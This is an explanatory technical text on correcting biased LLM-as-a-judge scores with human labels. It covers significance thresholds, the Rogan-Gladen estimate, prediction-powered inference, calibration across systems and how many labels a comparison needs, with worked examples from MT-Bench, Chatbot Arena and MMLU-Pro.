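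A judge can reverse a large difference. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) studied judges of search results rather than chat answers. It used human labels to put documents in an ideal order for each of 43 searches, then compared that order with one chosen by Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ideal order scored 0.89 according to the human labels and Gemini 1.5 Flash's order scored 0.75. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the documents, Flash's order led by 0.95 to 0.86. The human labels favoured the ideal order by design, but the judge's error is still large. Significance tests based on the judge's scores were also unreliable, missing one clear difference between real systems and finding another that the human labels did not support.

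In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than ones that included uncertainty about the judge and prompt, so the full errors were two to three times as large. The same factor on MT-Bench would raise the threshold for a paired gap from 0.33 to between 0.7 and 1.1 points. The real factor on MT-Bench is probably smaller, because a judge's general strictness cancels out when one system's score is subtracted from the other's.

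Two checks from *A Calibrated Instrument* can reveal problems with the whole procedure. In a null test, the evaluator compares two sets of answers from the same system, which should show no significant difference in about 95 percent of repetitions. In a positive control, the evaluator tests a system with a known fault, which the procedure should detect. Neither check rules out a bias towards one system's style. To check for that bias, the evaluator can compare the lengths and formats of the answers, repeat the evaluation with an unrelated judge, or collect human labels for some of the questions.

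### What to do about a gap of 0.1, 0.3 or 1.0 points

The advice below assumes a full MT-Bench run with 80 questions, one answer per question, a spread of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.5. A reader who has the actual ratings should calculate the paired standard error first.

- With a gap of 0.1, treat the order as unknown and choose between the systems on price, speed or other tests. If such a small difference matters, plan for about 1,760 questions, and check the judge for bias before paying for them.
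- With a gap of 0.3, the evidence is suggestive but falls just short of significance. Generate several new answers per question and add new questions, especially difficult ones. Be more sceptical if someone picked this comparison from many, or if the leading system writes longer answers.
- With a gap of 1.0, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the overall score, although it still is for a category of ten questions. Find out which questions produced the gap and read those answers. If the lead comes from faulty reference answers, formatting or a judge related to the winning system, more questions won't fix it.

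## Correcting judge scores with human labels

Adding more questions can't remove a judge's bias, but people can measure it by labelling some of the same answers. Suppose a judge model marks 1,100 answers and people also mark 100 of them. The evaluator can use these 100 answers, called the calibration set, to see how the judge errs and adjust the judge's score for the other 1,000. Length-controlled regression corrects for one chosen feature, while human labels capture the judge's error whatever its cause. But the labels can only correct the score towards the verdicts of the people who gave them, which is a weakness if those people voted carelessly.

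Judge scores need correction even when the agreement rate is high. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people on 85 percent of answers can still put a system's score 15 points too high or too low if all its errors go in one direction. If the errors raise one system's score and lower another's, they can hide a real gap of 30 points.

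### Sensitivity and specificity

In the simplest case, people and the judge call each answer good or bad. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers it rejects. Let θ be the share of a system's answers that people consider good. The judge correctly accepts a share θq₁ of all answers and wrongly accepts a share (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), so its total acceptance rate is

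p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses as its main example a judge that accepts 90 percent of good answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and rejects 70 percent of bad ones (a specificity of 0.7). If half of a system's answers are good, this judge accepts 60 percent of all its answers, made up of 45 percent that are good and 15 percent that are bad. If 90 percent are good, it accepts 84 percent, made up of 81 percent that are good and 3 percent that are bad. The judge overrates systems with less than 75 percent good answers and underrates those with more.

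The same formula can be written as p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, where J = q₀ + q₁ − 1. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. Here J is 0.6, so a real difference of 10 points between two systems shrinks to 6 in the judge's scores. Solving for θ reverses this:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

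Suppose the judge accepts 84 percent of system X's answers and 78 percent of system Y's. The corrected scores are (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 = 90 percent for X and (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 80 percent for Y, so the gap grows from 6 points to 10.

The correction enlarges the margin of error along with the gap, so the larger gap isn't stronger evidence that X is better. With 1,000 independent answers per system and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad answers, the raw gap is 6 ± 3.4 points and the corrected gap is 10 ± 6.0.

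### When labels alone are more precise

With n judged answers, and m₁ good and m₀ bad answers in the calibration set, the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Judging more answers reduces only the first term. Lee and colleagues say about 200 labels are enough for a 95 percent interval less than 10 points wide when their example judge accepts 30 percent of answers. But this judge would accept 30 percent even if every answer were bad, so the interval is cut off at zero, which makes it unusually short. If half the answers are good, the formula gives about 640 labels for that width, even with unlimited judged answers.

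About 380 human labels on a random sample would give the same precision without the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than this. Even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85 percent on both. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the verdicts were easier to predict, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

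Correction can damage a ranking that was already right. Lee and colleagues ranked six 2023 models from Chatbot Arena comparisons, using a tenth of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits, correction raised the share of splits in which all six models were ranked correctly from 0 to 37 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 7 to 40 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but lowered it from 86 to 46 percent for GPT-4.1. Correction helped GPT-4.1 only when 40 percent of the votes were used for calibration.

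### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. In its basic form, it takes the judge's average on the unlabelled answers and adds the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

estimate = (judge's average, unlabelled) + (people's average − judge's average, labelled)

Suppose the judge accepts 84 percent of 1,000 unlabelled answers from system X. On 100 labelled answers, it accepts 82 and people accept 87. The corrected estimate is 84 + (87 − 82) = 89 percent.

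This simple sum trusts the judge too much if its verdicts are only loosely related to people's. A refined version, PPI++, therefore starts from the human average and gives the judge's contribution a weight λ:

estimate = (people's average, labelled) + λ × (judge's average, unlabelled − judge's average, labelled)

With λ = 0, the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the basic form. The most precise choice is

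λ = Cov(human, judge) / [ (1 + m/n) × Var(judge) ]

where m is the number of labelled answers and n the number of unlabelled ones. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a system with 90 percent good answers, this gives about 0.37. The estimate becomes 87 + 0.37 × (84 − 82) = 87.7 percent. The judge's 1,000 extra verdicts make it about as precise as 128 human labels would, instead of the 100 that people provided.

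*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for yes/no verdicts and large samples, no standard method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. In the paper's simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

They also estimated how often Chatbot Arena voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used only 10 percent of the votes for calibration, or 41 to 49 per pair of models. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, intervals based on the raw verdicts missed the true win rate every time. The 90 percent intervals from PPI++ were reliable and 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. But the usual formula gives widths of about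 0.24 to 0.26 for that many votes without a judge, so the judges saved hardly any labels. The judges' J values were only 0.14 to 0.46.

PPI also works for scores that combine many labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to evaluating search engines, where people label single documents but each score covers a whole list of results.

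### One calibration for two systems

PPI needs labelled answers from every system, which is expensive for a team that tests a new version each week. The Rogan-Gladen formula seems cheaper, since an evaluator could measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new system has a different share of good answers. Reusing old labels with basic PPI gives a biased estimate when that share changes. If 75 percent of the labelled answers are good but only 50 percent of the new ones are, basic PPI with the example judge gives 60 percent.

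Reusing a calibration across systems requires the judge to treat equally good answers alike, whichever system wrote them. Judges may not do this, because they prefer certain formats and answers from related models. Suppose system Y writes plain prose and the judge accepts only 80 percent of its good answers, compared with 90 percent of X's. Y's corrected score is then (0.78 − 0.3)/0.5 = 96 percent, which is 6 points above X's, whereas the shared calibration put Y 10 points below X.

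Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that, with a shared calibration, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. When J is positive, the correction cannot change which system is ahead. If the judge has the order wrong, the correction keeps the wrong order and makes the gap look bigger.

Fiedler found a real case in MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice successor to MMLU. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered its biology questions. Judges saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used the answer key in place of human labels and a third of the 717 questions for calibration. The shared calibration used only Qwen's answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

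| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

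Mistral Large accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's. Some of the rejected answers may have deserved it for incomplete reasoning, even though they ended in the right letter. Either way, the verdicts measured something other than correctness, and the shared correction more than doubled the resulting error in Qwen's favour.

Separate calibrations removed the confident mistake but made the Rogan-Gladen intervals too wide to be useful. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so with a J of 0.09, an error of one point in the acceptance rate becomes an error of 11 points in the corrected score. PPI++ avoids this because the weight it gives the judge's scores approaches zero as J does, which leaves the average of the human labels.

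PPI++ got the direction right with the same number of labels as the shared calibration, but its estimates were about 10 points too high. The published error rates imply that Gemma led by about 13 points on the labelled questions, much more than on the others. With such weak judges, PPI++ could do little to correct for an unlucky sample.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. A clear difference rules out a shared calibration, as it did in biology, but an interval that includes zero doesn't show that sharing is safe. On the math questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the models were nearly tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. Using a shared calibration for both models still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ put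 Gemma less than one point behind.

### At most half of the labels

Even the best correction saves few labels if the judge is weak. Dorner and colleagues measure the saving by the correlation ρ between human and judge verdicts. However many answers the judge marks, an unbiased correction can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. They then prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50 percent but no higher than the system's own share of good answers. Each label is then worth at most two, so the judge can save at most half of them.

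The example of system X shows why. Of every 100 answers it gives, 90 are good and 10 are bad. The judge rejects 7 of the bad ones but also 9 of the good ones, so most of its rejections are wrong. It agrees with people on 88 percent of answers, yet ρ² is only 0.24, and each human label is worth at most 1.3 labels used without the judge. This is usual for a new frontier system that makes fewer mistakes than its judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit on a label's worth rises from two to four.

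The condition usually fails for win rates, because a judge can agree with people 85 percent of the time while the systems each win about half of their comparisons. The saving in labels is similar anyway. For two evenly matched systems and a judge that errs equally often in both directions, ρ² is (2 × 0.85 − 1)² = 0.49, so each human label combined with the judge's scores is as informative as 1.96 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench's expert votes with GPT-4 as the judge, and the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never exceeded it. At 70 percent agreement, which GPT-4 had on MT-Bench's closest pairs, the factor is only 1.2.

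### Bounds on the judge's errors

The limit applies to unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias to reduce random error. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates by finding the combination that makes the observed verdicts most probable. It keeps the error rates within set bounds, which prevents a small calibration set from producing implausible values.

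The current version of the method calculates the bounds from the labelled answers. Each pair of bounds contains the true rate with a probability of 75 percent, and more labels make the bounds tighter. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the mean squared error was up to about 9 percent lower than with other methods, roughly the reduction that 10 percent more labels would give. Dividing the answers into groups by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30 percent.

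If the bounds exclude the judge's true error rates, the estimate will be biased no matter how much data is added. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, the most harmful mistake is a wrong bound on how often the judge rejects good answers. Taking the bounds from another system's answers would bring back the problem of shared calibration. So far, the method handles only yes/no verdicts.

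### Win rates and scores from 1 to 10

The yes/no case extends to pairwise verdicts and ratings. For a win rate, θ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer X. Sensitivity is how often the judge picks X when people do, and specificity is how often it picks Y when people pick Y. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge favours X's style and has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75. X's raw win rate is 55 percent, and the correction brings it to (0.55 − 0.25)/0.6 = 50 percent. These formulas leave out ties, which PPI can include as half a win.

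The Rogan-Gladen method is harder to apply to ratings because it requires the probability of each judge rating given each human rating. On a scale from 1 to 10, that means 90 rates, many of them for ratings that people rarely give. Lee and colleagues simulated a simpler case, with 1,000 papers in six categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept" and 200 labels. The judge put about 312 papers in "weak accept" when 250 belonged there, and the correction reduced the estimate to about 265. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories.

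Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the average gap between judge and human ratings on the labelled answers from the judge's average on the unlabelled ones. If the judge averages 8.5 on the labelled answers and people average 7.9, the gap is 0.6, so a judge average of 8.6 on the unlabelled answers gives a basic estimate of 8.6 − 0.6 = 8.0. When human ratings don't rise point for point with judge ratings, Chen and colleagues get narrower confidence intervals by first estimating the average human rating for each judge rating. To compare two systems, an evaluator can apply PPI to the difference between their scores on each question, which keeps the advantage of paired analysis.

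### How many labels a comparison needs

The table shows roughly how many human verdicts are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting that one system is better, at the 5 percent significance level. These numbers apply when there are no ties, the judge errs equally in both directions, the PPI weight is optimal, and the judge has scored far more comparisons than humans have labelled.

| True win rate | People only | Judge with 70% agreement | Judge with 85% agreement | Judge with 95% agreement |
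|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 3,140 | 2,630 | 1,600 | 600 |
| 55% | 780 | 660 | 400 | 150 |
| 60% | 200 | 165 | 100 | 40 |

The same reasoning applies to ratings. If the difference between two systems' human ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a real gap of 0.3 takes about 200 questions with both answers rated by people. Combining the human ratings with a judge's scores reduces this to about 100 if the judge's score differences have a correlation of 0.7 with the human ones. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so people could rate them all. A correction is useful only when there are many more questions than people can label.

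A smaller set of human labels is still useful for checking the judge. If the judge and people disagree on 15 percent of answers, 100 labels are enough to estimate the judge's average bias to within about 8 points. That is precise enough to detect a judge that scores a system 15 points too high, but not to tell whether a two-point lead is real.

The labelled answers must be a random sample from each system being compared. If people label only the answers on which two judges disagree, the judge will look less accurate than it is and the correction will be too large. The evaluator can reuse the labels with a new judge by having it score the same answers, but a new system needs its own labels.
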